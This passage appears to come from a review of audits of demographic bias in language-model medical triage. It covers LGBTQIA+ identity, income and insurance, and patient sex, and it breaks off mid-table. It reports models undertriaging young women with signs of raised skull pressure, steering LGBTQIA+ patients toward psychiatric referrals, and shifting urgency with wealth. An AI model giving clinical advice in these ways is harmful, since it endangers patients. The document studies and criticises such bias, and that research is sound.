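Counts of referrals give little information about the reasoning behind them. Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025) instead evaluated whole answers in *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*. They wrote 38 prompts with specialists in LGBTQIA+ health and gave them to the May 2024 versions of four LLMs. Of these prompts, 21 mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and 17 were matching prompts that did not. Medically trained reviewers marked an answer as inappropriate if it was unsafe, inaccurate or biased, or breached privacy. Depending on the model, they marked 43% to 62% of answers as inappropriate when the prompt mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity, and 47% to 65% when it did not.

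The models were about equally unreliable for everyone. The study could have missed a moderate difference, because the team ran each prompt once and a single answer shifts the rate by about five percentage points. But the kinds of error differed. One model listed borderline personality disorder first for a transfeminine patient with insomnia and left it off the list for a matching male patient. A model told a gay man with a runny nose and a cough to "be honest" about his symptoms, but did not give that advice to the man in the matching prompt. Models also treated low libido in asexual patients as a symptom of illness.

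Prejudice explains at most part of this. GPT-4o recommended an electrocardiogram for a healthy basketball player who had come for a sports physical, partly because his notes mentioned an interest in cardiology as a career. Chang and colleagues call this over-anchoring, which means that models give too much weight to whatever the notes mention, especially near the beginning. Over-anchoring can explain why the word "gay" changes an answer at all, but not why the answer shifts towards sexually transmitted infections or a personality disorder. Learned stereotypes seem the likelier cause of that shift.

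The prompts also included cases in which identity should affect care. None of the four models suggested doxycycline, an antibiotic used to prevent some sexually transmitted infections, for a patient who had condomless sex with both men and women.

### Newer models

The effect did not shrink in GPT-5. In the rerun by Omar and colleagues, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases for several LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups. GPT-5 also recommended advanced testing less often for several marginalised groups. The published summary figures do not show whether these were the same patients who received more mental health screening recommendations. If they were, that would be much closer to overshadowing than anything in the gastroenterology audit.

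*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI*, a preprint from May 2026, applied the same benchmark to OpenEvidence, an LLM that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of US physicians use every day. OpenEvidence recommended mental health screening in 9% of responses for patients with no label, 22% to 24% for transgender patients, 47% for Black transgender women and 78% to 87% for unhoused patients. Triage, workup and treatment hardly varied with the label. Basing answers on the literature did not prevent the disparity in screening, perhaps because the literature contains so many papers on mental illness in these groups.

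*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (Callihoo, Singh et al., 2026) found a milder pattern in a later model, ChatGPT 5.3. In March 2026, the researchers took 50 real questions sent to an online counselling site and submitted each in three versions: the original, one that said the writer was straight, and one that said the writer was, for example, gay or transgender. The answers mentioned the writer's identity for 39 of the 50 LGBTQIA+ versions and 2 of the 50 straight ones. The researchers judged this focus unnecessary in nine LGBTQIA+ versions and no straight ones. One answer, to a gay man who asked why he could no longer laugh, discussed the social pressures on gay men, which he had not mentioned.

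The practical advice was broadly the same in all three versions. The counts are probably too high, because the researchers ran each version three times and counted a behaviour if it appeared even once, and because the coders could see which version they were reading. But these problems would not explain a split of 39 to 2. Everyone in the test was already asking for psychological help, so the results do not show whether ChatGPT 5.3 would send a gay man with back pain to a psychologist.

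Other kinds of bias have shrunk. On *FairMedQA* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions, the difference in accuracy between demographic groups was 8 percentage points smaller for GPT-5-Mini than for GPT-4.1-Mini. A plausible reason for the contrast is that developers can train a model to give the known answer to a medical exam question, but there is no agreed answer to whether a patient with a sore back should also see a psychologist.

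### The argument that extra referrals do harm

The case against these referrals rests on three premises:

1. The patient's orientation or gender identity has no bearing on the complaint.
2. The model recommends the referral because of that identity, and would not otherwise have done so.
3. The referral costs the patient something, and its benefits do not make up for the cost.

If all three premises hold, the patient is worse off for being LGBTQIA+. The first is true of most emergency visits but not all, as the doxycycline example shows. The second has the best evidence because a counterfactual audit tests it directly, although the effect is reversed for some models and complaints.

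The third premise is the least studied, and none of these audits followed a patient through a referral. An extra referral takes time and money, and it adds an entry to the record that later readers may misinterpret. It may also reduce trust. Chang and colleagues cite a US survey in which 16% of LGBTQ people reported discrimination in healthcare and 18% had avoided care for fear of mistreatment. Someone who comes in with stomach pain and is referred to a psychologist may well stay home next time. These harms are much smaller if a clinician offers the referral and the patient can refuse it than if software books it automatically.

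### Higher rates of depression

The strongest reply in the models' defence is that LGBTQ patients do have more mental illness. Frank-Dixon, Maneval and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Emergency and Outpatient Mental Health Services by LGBTQ Populations*, compared 10,727 LGBTQ patients of the Geisinger Health System, which serves a mainly rural population, with 21,448 controls matched on age and insurance. These are the figures for adults over five years:

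| | Lesbian, gay or bisexual | Transgender or gender-diverse | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of major depression | 39.0% | 50.6% | 16.1% |
| Emergency visit for suicidal thoughts | 2.7% | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| Share of emergency visits that were for mental health | 4% | 16% | 5% |

On these figures, a doctor who asks 100 lesbian, gay or bisexual adults about depression will find more than twice as many cases as among 100 controls. A patient who isn't asked could die. From this point of view, a model that recommends more assessments for these patients reflects a real difference in rates of depression.

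The difference in depression diagnoses may be somewhat exaggerated. Lesbian, gay and bisexual adults had 3.6 outpatient visits a year, compared with 2.0 for controls, so doctors had more opportunities to diagnose them. The study also identified most LGBTQ patients from forms on which they had disclosed their identity, and people in mental health care may be more likely to disclose it. The emergency visits for suicidal thoughts are harder to explain this way. LGBTQ patients do have a real need for mental health care, but a model that refers patients by identity is a poor way to meet it.

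One reason is that mental health symptoms are common among emergency patients. In *Mental Health Symptom Screening Among Adult Emergency Department Patients*, 54.1% of adults screened positive for at least one condition, and 22.3% had moderate to severe symptoms of depression. A positive screen is not a diagnosis, and many of these people would not need a referral. Still, OpenEvidence's 9% referral rate for unlabelled patients looks low, and its larger error may be failing to refer patients who need it.

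Suppose that 76 of 1,000 adults are LGBTQ, in line with the 7.6% of Americans cited in Frank-Dixon et al. If 39% of them have depression, that is about 30 people, compared with about 149 of the other 924 adults. A rule that referred all LGBTQ patients and nobody else would reach only about one in six of the people with depression, and 46 of its 76 referrals would go to people without it. Asking everyone the same questions would find both the 30 and the 149 without using anyone's orientation. This takes staff time, however, and the choice is harder for a department that cannot screen everyone.

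Mental health accounted for a slightly smaller share of emergency visits among lesbian, gay and bisexual adults than among controls (last row of the table), so knowing that a patient is gay gives a triage nurse no reason to suspect that a particular visit is psychiatric. The argument is weaker for transgender and gender-diverse adults, whose share was three times that of controls, though about five in six of their visits were for other reasons.

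This second argument won't persuade a doctor who accepts that the visit is about something physical but wants to use it to check for unrelated depression. That doctor has a good reason to screen, but the same reason applies to straight patients. Whether the frequency of a disease in a group should ever change an individual's care is a wider question, and it is harder to answer when the disease could explain the symptoms.

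### A broken ankle and a chest pain

A model might recommend an X-ray, a cast and a mental health assessment for a bisexual woman who has broken her ankle on the stairs. If it drops the assessment when "bisexual" is deleted or changed to "heterosexual", the first two premises hold and the referral is unwarranted. This is not overshadowing, because the model still recommends the X-ray and the cast. The referral probably does little harm beyond wasting an appointment and perhaps insulting her. The same referral is appropriate if every patient in the department fills in a depression questionnaire and her score is high. It is also appropriate if she says that she jumped or that her partner pushed her, since staff should follow up either answer with any patient.

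Suppose a bisexual man with a history of panic attacks arrives with chest pain. Panic attacks can cause chest pain, so his history is relevant and a mental health referral may be sensible. Aljohani and colleagues separate details like this from clearly non-clinical ones such as race, because a clinician has to judge whether a change in urgency is appropriate. But people who have panic attacks also have heart attacks. If the model attributes his pain to panic and lowers his priority, or leaves out the ECG and the blood test for heart damage, that would be overshadowing in the strict sense, and he could die of an untreated heart attack.

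An audit needs to test his case with "bisexual" removed and, separately, with "panic attacks" removed. Removing "bisexual" should change nothing. Removing "panic attacks" may reasonably change the mental health referral, but the heart tests should be recommended with or without it. Counting referrals alone would miss the dangerous error of omitting those tests and might flag a sensible referral as bias.

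The closest direct test of overshadowing in LLMs concerned one psychiatric condition hiding another. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* used cases of trauma survivors whose actual problem was something else, such as obsessive-compulsive disorder. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude chose the right diagnosis every time. Llama chose post-traumatic stress disorder in 37.5% of the obsessive-compulsive cases, but only when the trauma was sexual. The results are encouraging for three of the four models, but the models chose from set options in cases written to have one right answer. A man with chest pain in a busy emergency department is a harder case, and the UT Southwestern finding that a history of psychiatric emergencies can lower a deteriorating patient's priority suggests that some models would get it wrong whatever his orientation.

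## Income, insurance and housing in language-model triage

Audits of income and insurance in LLM triage often record only how dangerous the model considers a symptom or only where it tells the patient to go, which is one reason their results seem to contradict each other. If a woman without health insurance asks about a worrying headache, her insurance has no bearing on how dangerous the headache is. It may affect where she should go, because a clinic can turn her away but a US emergency department cannot.

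A patient may tell a model about their finances ("I'm uninsured"), or the model may infer them from something like a ZIP code, which is a weak proxy for any one household's income. Staff can fairly easily leave a patient's statement about insurance out of a prompt, but it is harder to remove everything a model could use to infer income, since many ordinary details carry some information about it.

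### One headache, three models

Wong tested both kinds of signal on Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, models in the price range developers are likely to use for high-volume triage. The symptoms were always two weeks of constant headache that painkillers did not relieve, blurred vision, nausea most mornings and spots before the eyes. These suggest raised pressure inside the skull, which needs urgent evaluation in any patient. Each model had to rate severity from 1 to 10 and recommend the emergency room (ER), a doctor's appointment or self-care.

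For the stated signal, Wong compared a version with no social information with five versions that each added one sentence, and ran each version 30 times per model. These are the versions with the lowest and highest rates of ER referral:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% (lives in a "nicer" postcode) | 73% (public housing; uninsured) | 50 points |
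| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% (private insurance, job in finance) | 100% (uninsured) | 37 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87% (two jobs, no insurance) | 100% (uninsured) | 13 points |

Gemini and Claude clearly sent poorer patients to the ER more often. Wong reports the same pattern for GPT-5.4-mini but calls it only suggestive, and even that seems too strong. The model's highest and lowest ER rates were both for uninsured patients, and they differ by four answers out of 30. Comparing the highest and lowest of six rates also exaggerates any spread. A model that sent 95% of patients to the ER regardless of what they said about themselves would show a spread of about 10 points by chance, and one that sent 70% would show about 20. The spreads for Gemini and Claude are much larger than that.

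Gemini's average severity score stayed between 7.8 and 8.0 in every version, even as its referral rate tripled. So the model gave each patient the same danger rating and changed only the destination. (A ten-point score that hovers around 8 is a blunt instrument, and a small change in the assessment of danger might not show up in it.)

For the inferred signal, Wong added only a ZIP code, from a rich or a poor part of each of six US metropolitan areas. Gemini referred 75.1% of patients from the poor ZIP codes to the ER and 63.7% of those from the rich ones, a gap of 11.4 points. The poor ZIP code had the higher rate in all six pairs, with gaps from 7.3 points in Chicago to 16.0 in New York. The overall gap was 11.9 points when Wong repeated the test with less randomness in the model's answers. Claude showed no gap. GPT-5.4-mini had a pooled gap of 2.0 points that was nominally significant (p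 = 0.03), but the poorer ZIP code had the higher rate in only two of the six pairs, so Wong does not consider the effect reliable.

Gemini was therefore the only one of the three models whose output changed with the ZIP code, and an audit that used only stated descriptors would have missed this. It is less certain that Gemini was responding to income, because Wong did not control for the areas' racial composition or density, and a model could associate a ZIP code with either.

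None of Gemini's 2,100 answers to patients with a ZIP code mentioned income, cost, access to care or location. They repeated the same clinical warning signs whether or not the model chose the ER. A doctor reviewing these answers one at a time would find nothing to object to, because the gap appears only when the model's choices are compared across many patients.

Wong then added an instruction to assess urgency independently of occupation, insurance and address, and to rate it on the worst plausible cause of the symptoms. Gemini's ZIP-code gap fell from 11.4 to 5.8 points, although it widened in the San Francisco Bay Area pair. Its spread on stated signals fell from 50 points to 17, and Claude's fell from 37 to zero. It is hard to tell which half of the instruction narrowed the gaps, because considering the worst plausible cause of this headache should send every patient to the ER, which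 would close a gap even if the model remained just as sensitive to wealth.

### Urgency ratings for children

Aljohani and colleagues asked for an ESI level instead of a destination. The patients, all children, were already in the emergency department, so the only thing at stake was their priority. The team took 352 real visits, added one phrase at a time to each, and calculated

ΔESI = level with the phrase − level without it

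Level 1 is the most urgent, so a positive result means the model rated the child as less urgent when the phrase was added. Aljohani and colleagues call this an undertriage shift, although the model's rating without the phrase may have been wrong.

The team tested ten open models, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers. They dropped one because it gave the same answer in all five repeat runs for fewer than 4% of cases. They instructed every model in the prompt to ignore insurance, neighbourhood income and housing, so any remaining shifts occurred despite an instruction much like Wong's.

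The detailed results cover the original Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and a version that the team fine-tuned (trained further) on triage cases. The table gives the share of cases that moved in each direction.

| Added phrase | Original: less urgent | Original: more urgent | Fine-tuned: less urgent | Fine-tuned: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% | 7.7% | 0.9% |
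| Uninsured | 14.5% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The original model rated children as less urgent if their families seemed well off, and as more urgent if they lived in a poor area or had unstable housing. A sick child from a rich neighbourhood would therefore wait longer than an equally sick child from a poor one.

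In the insurance rows, the direction of the apparent bias depends on the comparison. "Uninsured" moved far more children down than up, so an auditor who compared it with no mention of insurance would conclude that the model disadvantages uninsured children. But "commercial insurance" moved even more children down, so an auditor who compared the two phrases would conclude that the model favours the uninsured. Both conclusions are correct, and a hospital that records insurance for every patient should care about the second.

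After fine-tuning, the model changed its rating in 5.27% of cases, down from 16.02%, across all the added phrases, including those about language, arrival time and crowding. Two larger models changed their ratings more often. GPT-OSS-120B, which is many times the size, did so in 40.75% of cases, and MedGemma-27B-IT, which Google built for medicine, did so in 41.18%.

A model that gave every child level 3 would score 0%, the best possible result, on this test. To rule that out, the team added clinical findings that should change the level. Adding that the child was having a seizure led the fine-tuned model to move every case to a more urgent level, and adding severe pain did the same in 90% of cases. The model therefore does respond to new medical information. A plausible reason is that it was trained on more than 117,000 case descriptions, each paired with the level a nurse had chosen, which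 gave it many examples linking symptoms to levels.

This is the most encouraging result in the literature on income, but it concerns one small model. Some of the original pattern remained. A phrase about a low-deprivation neighbourhood led the model to rate 5.1% of children (18) as less urgent, compared with 1.1% (4) for a phrase about a high-deprivation neighbourhood. The model would also have learned any bias in the nurses' ratings. Aljohani and colleagues also report that the model stayed stable on 245 ESI handbook-style cases from outside the hospital, but its training set included 245 handbook-style cases. If these are the same cases, this second test was not independent.

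### Phrases that carry more than income

A patient's poverty is hard to describe without also giving medical information. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* found that, for three quarters of its 32 characteristics, the favourable and unfavourable phrases led GPT-4o-mini to assign significantly different ESI levels on average. But the unfavourable phrase about insurance describes a patient who "is uninsured and reports delaying care due to cost concerns". An infection left for a week is more worrying than one that began yesterday, so a triage nurse might reasonably react to the delay, and the test cannot separate the effect of the delay from that of being uninsured.

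The same study shows how a model can favour one group through a detail that seems legitimate. GPT-4o-mini rated patients who came by ambulance as more urgent. In the hospital's records, White patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients of the same acuity. A model that treats ambulance arrival as a sign of urgency would therefore favour White patients even if race were never mentioned. It would also disadvantage poor patients if fear of the bill keeps them from using ambulances, though the study examined only race.

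In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave three Chinese LLMs (Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan) 19 cases from emergency departments and outpatient clinics. They varied the patients' sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance in every combination and collected 45,600 answers. The models recommended referral to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often for uninsured patients than for insured ones, and 0.8 points more often for low-income patients than for high-income ones. The insurance effect was significant in 16 of the 19 cases, although most of it came from Qwen.

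Liu and colleagues interpret these referrals as a possible refusal to treat. That would resemble what US hospitals do when they transfer uninsured patients with lung disease more often than privately insured ones. The referrals could instead be to cheaper public hospitals, which would be kinder, but we cannot tell which from the referral rate alone.

Education had a smaller effect, and its direction varied. The largest effect was for a clinic patient whose correct diagnosis was a panic attack. The models listed that diagnosis among their top three in 53.3% of answers when the patient had only been to primary school and in 31.8% when the patient had been to university.

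### ChatGPT Health and barriers to care

In the test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer tool, barriers to care, including lack of insurance or transport, did not usually change the advice, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). But NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks* (2026) reports that the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out clinically important differences.

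The confidence intervals were probably very wide for emergencies. The tool's 52% undertriage rate is based on 64 answers, from four cases in 16 versions each. If half of those versions included a barrier, the rates with and without one would have to differ by about 25 percentage points to reach significance. An effect the size of Gemini's ZIP-code gap would very likely not reach it. The lack of a significant difference is therefore not evidence that the tool treats poor and rich patients alike in an emergency.

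The 52% figure is also less solid than it looks. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found that the four cases involve only two illnesses, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and that asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. They then gave the basic version of these cases to six other leading LLMs. The models undertriaged 17% of the time in the original multiple-choice format, 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter.

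The scorers had classed every failed free-text answer as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours", but many of these answers told the patient to get seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department at once if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have shown that the 52% figure is a poor estimate of how often such tools fail in emergencies generally, but they did not test ChatGPT Health, so they have not shown that it is safe.

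Their work also has an implication for poor patients that they do not explore. "Get seen today" is sound advice for someone who has a doctor to call, but someone without one still has to find a place to get care, which is the hardest part.

### Why the direction differs

LLMs in the Mount Sinai audits recommended scans less often for low-income patients, whereas Wong's models sent poorer patients to the ER more often. These results are compatible because the models were answering different questions. If a model had learned from its training text that poor patients cannot pay or get appointments, it would send them to the ER, which has to see them, and skip the expensive scan that nobody will pay for. It might also refer them to another hospital, as the Chinese models did. A single assumption about money could therefore produce all three patterns. Sending patients to the ER probably helps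 them, but skipping scans and referring them elsewhere may not.

Wong offers an explanation of this kind for the ER referrals but acknowledges inferring it from the direction of the effect, since access never appears in the models' stated reasoning. This explanation doesn't account for every result. Liu and colleagues found no difference in advanced imaging by income or insurance, so the effect on scans is not universal. An assumption about ability to pay also gives no reason for an urgency rating to rise. If anything, a model that predicted fewer tests for a poor child would choose a less urgent ESI level, but the original Qwen model chose a more urgent one. It seems more likely that the model treated hardship as a sign of higher risk and financial comfort as a sign of lower risk.

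Something similar may explain the results for homeless patients in the preprint by Omar and colleagues. Homelessness raised recommendations for hospital admission more than any other descriptor. In one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, it raised the average answer by 0.23 on a scale from 0 (outpatient care) to 3 (intensive care). "Low-income" had no such effect. Unlike low income alone, homelessness gives a doctor an obvious reason to hesitate over discharge. An audit that grouped both kinds of patients as poor would therefore understate the effect of homelessness.

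Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, set out two opposite predictions about how training may bias a model. Hospitals have long given special treatment to the wealthy and well connected, so a model that learned from human writing might do the same. But developers train models further to avoid discrimination, which could teach them to favour patients who seem less privileged.

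Researchers asked a version of GPT-5 to choose between two patients for a scarce service, such as a place with a complex care team or an early specialist appointment. The prompt stated that both had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. Over 30,618 choices, the model consistently favoured patients of lower status. It chose a chief executive, surgeon or other high-status professional over an otherwise identical hourly service worker 30.5% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. It chose major donors and friends of the hospital's leadership almost as rarely.

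This fits the second prediction, at least for this model, but Gandhi and Balas could not examine its training, so the cause remains a guess. High-status patients were at a disadvantage in all seven scenarios. The effect was strongest for a financial support package, where it is easy to see why someone would pass over a hedge fund manager even if told that the patients' needs were equal. The model was also influenced by the order of the patients, which has no social meaning, and chose whichever patient came first in the prompt 76.6% of the time.

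LLMs are not consistently biased for or against poorer patients. Most of the effects in these studies favour poorer patients in decisions about urgency, emergency referral and scarce services, but some go against them in decisions about scans and transfers to other hospitals. A hospital would need to test its own model on the decision it plans to hand over, using the wording in its records.

### A patient who cannot get an appointment

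The patient with the headache might be an uninsured man who has already phoned two clinics and cannot get an appointment next week. An insured patient with the same symptoms could go to a doctor's office instead of the ER, but the ER is this man's only option for care. Advising both patients to "see your doctor" would be formally equal treatment, but it would leave the uninsured man without care. Clinicians routinely consider access to care when they decide whether someone can safely go home, and it would be odd to forbid software to do the same.

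Because of this argument, Wong describes the finding as an inconsistency instead of an error. The argument is good for this man but much weaker for a patient who has given only a ZIP code. Many people in poor areas have insurance and a regular doctor. If a model sends them to the ER for something a clinic could handle, they face an unnecessary bill and may be the least able to pay it. They also can't correct the mistake. If a nurse said she was sending them to the ER because they might struggle to get an appointment, they could reply that they had one the next day, but Gemini's explanations mentioned only symptoms.

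The argument about access to follow-up gives a reason to send the uninsured man to the ER, but no reason to keep the insured man away. Both men should go with this headache, so access to follow-up should not affect the decision. In Wong's test, Gemini failed to refer 36% of patients from rich ZIP codes and 25% of those from poor ones, although both groups had symptoms that needed urgent evaluation equally.

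Access matters more when a problem can wait two days but not a month. For example, an infected cut may look mild today but need another check in two days. An insured patient can book a clinic visit, while an uninsured patient who has no clinic may have to return to the emergency department. A tool that tells him so gives better advice than one that ignores his situation. It should give both patients the same danger rating and explain why it sends them to different places.

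None of this justifies the shifts in the ESI ratings. Those children had already reached the emergency department, and whether their parents can get an appointment next week has no bearing on who should be seen first. The access argument also counts against the Chinese models if they advised uninsured patients to go elsewhere when those patients had already reached a hospital that could treat them.

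A tool could avoid most of the guesswork about access to care by asking, "If you needed to see a doctor in the next two days, could you?" The answer would help a rich patient whose doctor is away as much as a poor patient who has no doctor, and the tool would not need the ZIP code. LLMs already ask questions when the format allows it. Of the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 37% included at least one direct question to the patient. In the original test of ChatGPT Health, the tool was told to choose an answer even if it would normally have asked for more information.

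## Sex and gender: when disease frequency changes a patient's urgency

A doctor learns little about a patient's disease from their insurance but more from their sex, because many diseases are much more common in women or in men. There may therefore be a medical reason for a model to rate a man's and a woman's urgency differently, which makes an audit for sex bias harder to interpret than one for income bias.

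Base-rate reasoning means using how common a disease is in a group to judge how likely a member of that group is to have it. For example, a doctor suspects a heart attack sooner in a 60-year-old with chest pain than in a 20-year-old. A stereotype is a belief about a group that is false or irrelevant to the question, such as the idea that women exaggerate their pain. A true statistic, such as the higher rate of depression among LGBTQ patients, can work like a stereotype if it is irrelevant to the patient's complaint.

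Cases in which the patient's sex should make no difference can help distinguish bias from differences in disease frequency. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, wrote 50 such cases and asked four older LLMs for the five most likely diagnoses. When they changed only the patient's sex, at least one diagnosis differed in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. Base rates cannot explain this if the cases were as neutral as the team intended, but chance might explain much of it. The lists for men and women overlapped less when the team made the models' answers more random, and the team did not compare two sets of answers for the same sex.

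The team also left out each patient's sex and asked the models to guess it. All four labelled every cardiology case male and every psychiatry case female. This makes the bias look larger than it is, because someone who believes that 55% of cardiology patients are men will still guess "male" every time, and most specialties had only one case.

### A likelier diagnosis and a more dangerous one

Idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) is raised pressure inside the skull without a tumour, a clot or any other cause that doctors can find. It mostly affects women of childbearing age. IIH can permanently damage sight but is not life-threatening, whereas a tumour or a clot in the brain's veins can kill.

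Knoche, Guelsoy and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroimaging outcomes in suspected papilledema*, studied emergency patients in Berlin. In 124 of them, doctors confirmed papilloedema, a swelling of the optic nerve caused by raised pressure. The percentages in the paper give roughly these numbers:

| | IIH | Another cause | Share with another cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 64 | 21 | 25% |
| Men | 16 | 23 | 59% |

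The other causes were mostly tumours, a build-up of fluid in the brain, and clots. For a woman, IIH was three times as likely as all of these together, so a doctor who had to pick one diagnosis would most likely be right with IIH.

Deciding how urgent a case is requires a different calculation. Suppose that delay does 100 times as much harm to a patient with a dangerous cause as an unnecessary trip to the ER does to anyone else. (The 100 is invented.) Sending the patient is then worthwhile if

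probability of a dangerous cause × 100 > 1

or, in other words, if the probability is above 1%. Both 25% and 59% are far above it. The Berlin patients had already seen an eye doctor who suspected papilloedema, so the probabilities would be lower for everyone with a headache and blurred vision. But even if only one in ten of those people had raised pressure, the probabilities would be about 2.5% for women and 6% for men, and both should still go. A difference in base rates should change the decision only when it puts one group above the threshold and the other below it.

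### The same headache in men and women

Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave the headache from the income tests to the same three models, and this time varied only the patient's age and sex. Each model answered each of seven versions 30 times, which makes 630 answers. These are the shares of patients whom the models sent to the ER:

| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
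|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

At age 25, all three models sent women far less often than men. The abstract gives p < 0.001 for all three gaps, but the results section gives p = 0.011 for Gemini's, which is still significant after correction for multiple comparisons. At 38, only Gemini had a clear gap, and GPT-5.4-mini's could be chance (p = 0.08). At 65, no model had a clear gap. As in the income tests, the models changed where they sent patients much more than they changed the severity score, which averaged between 7 and 9 out of 10 for every group.

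Wong attributes the gap to "diagnostic substitution", in which the model diagnoses a condition common in young women and then treats the case as less urgent. Gemini diagnosed idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) in all women aged 25 or 38, 77% of 25-year-old men, 27% of 38-year-old men, and no patients aged 65. Claude named IIH for every 25-year-old of either sex, but it also listed a possible brain mass for 96.7% of the men that age and sent the same percentage of those men to the ER.

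This explanation fits the age pattern well but does not account for every answer. Gemini mentioned a possible mass in 87% of its answers about women aged 25 but sent none of the women to the ER. Claude diagnosed IIH in 26 of the 30 women aged 38 and sent all 30 to the ER. So a diagnosis of IIH does not always lower the urgency, nor does mentioning a possible tumour always raise it. Wong's answer format listed the diagnosis before the action, so asking for the action first would help to show whether the diagnosis influences the decision.

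The study covers one set of symptoms and has no clinicians' answers for comparison. Many of the answers that recommended a doctor's appointment for women also advised urgent or prompt assessment, so the percentages may overstate the practical difference.

### Is a lower urgency for women medically justified?

Cho (2026), in *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, argues that a tool that ignores sex is biased towards the people who dominate its data, who are often men. For example, a woman's heart rate variability normally falls in the second half of her menstrual cycle, and software that doesn't account for this may wrongly classify the fall as a sign of anxiety. Instructing a model to ignore a patient's sex can therefore make its answers worse.

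The strongest evidence for treating young women's headaches as less urgent comes from eye clinics in one Minnesota county. In *Etiology of Papilledema in Patients in the Eye Clinic Setting*, Crum, Kilgore and colleagues (2020) studied patients with papilloedema of unknown cause. Of the 42 who fitted the typical profile of IIH (obese women aged 15 to 45 with no neurological signs of damage to a particular part of the brain), 40 had it. Seven of the 19 other patients had a different condition. They conclude that everyone with papilloedema needs a brain scan, but that the scan may be less urgent for patients with the typical profile if the swelling doesn't threaten their sight. On this view, the models did roughly what a specialist would do.

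However, the specialist has examined the patient's eyes and knows her weight, whereas Wong's models had only their patient's age (25) and sex (female). Even among patients with the full profile, two of 42 had a more dangerous cause. That is about 5%, which is above the threshold in the example, although two patients are too few for a reliable estimate. The woman in Wong's test also felt sick most mornings, and in Berlin the odds of a cause other than IIH were three times as high in patients with nausea and vomiting.

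Even a confident diagnosis of idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) would not make waiting safe. The consensus guideline *Idiopathic intracranial hypertension* recommends that a patient with suspected IIH have a brain MRI within 24 hours, or an urgent CT if that is impossible, and a scan of the brain's veins within 24 hours to exclude a clot. Doctors can diagnose IIH only after ruling out the dangerous causes, so a model that lowers a patient's urgency because IIH seems likely could delay the scans needed to rule them out.

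The usual reply to the objection is that urgency should depend on the worst plausible cause, not the most likely one. This seems right, but base rates are still needed to decide which causes are plausible, or every headache would be a possible tumour. Sex can also add a plausible cause. A 25-year-old woman with lower abdominal pain may have an ectopic pregnancy, which is a good reason to see her before a man with the same pain. The rule forbids lowering a patient's urgency because the most likely cause is milder when a dangerous one is still plausible.

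The rule does not settle whether the patient has to go to the ER. Only one of the 225 patients with suspected papilloedema in Berlin needed urgent surgery, and Knoche and colleagues think an MRI within 24 to 48 hours may be safe for those who are stable. An appointment today and a scan tomorrow would meet that standard, but an appointment in three weeks would not. The 90-point gap between the young men and the young women is hard to defend whether the appointments were quick enough, in which case Claude may have overtriaged the men, or too slow, in which case it undertriaged the women.

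### Swapping the sex in real emergency records

Two French studies used LLMs trained on real triage records, which can show patterns across an emergency department that a single headache case cannot. In *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained four models and found that women got lower severity ratings than men with identical clinical notes. The team's later study found gaps of 1.1 percentage points in Bordeaux and 2.2 points in US records.

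In the later study, the gap was largest among patients in the middle of the five-level scale and negligible among the most urgent. It was also larger in records from female nurses and close to zero in those from male nurses, who triaged far fewer patients. Guerra-Adames and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned a pattern in the recorded decisions, since random errors should not depend on who the nurse was.

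Guerra-Adames and colleagues point out that they compare ratings of the same case with the patient's sex swapped, so the gap can't come from men in emergency departments being sicker on average. But the nurses may still have been reasoning from base rates. If they know that a given chest pain is more often a heart attack in a man, they will rate him as more urgent, and a model trained on their ratings will learn to do the same. In the Western Australian study by Stewart and colleagues, men with chest pain were about twice as likely as women to have a serious outcome. The swap shows that sex affected the rating, but not whether the reason was prejudice or a real difference in risk.

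*EQUITRIAGE* also gave its five general-purpose LLMs 9,346 pairs of cases from a Boston hospital, with the patient's sex and first name swapped. In the table, the ratio is the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level divided by the number in which the man did. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the percentage-point difference between these outcomes, with a plus sign where women fared worse.

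| Model | Pairs with different levels | Ratio | Net shift |
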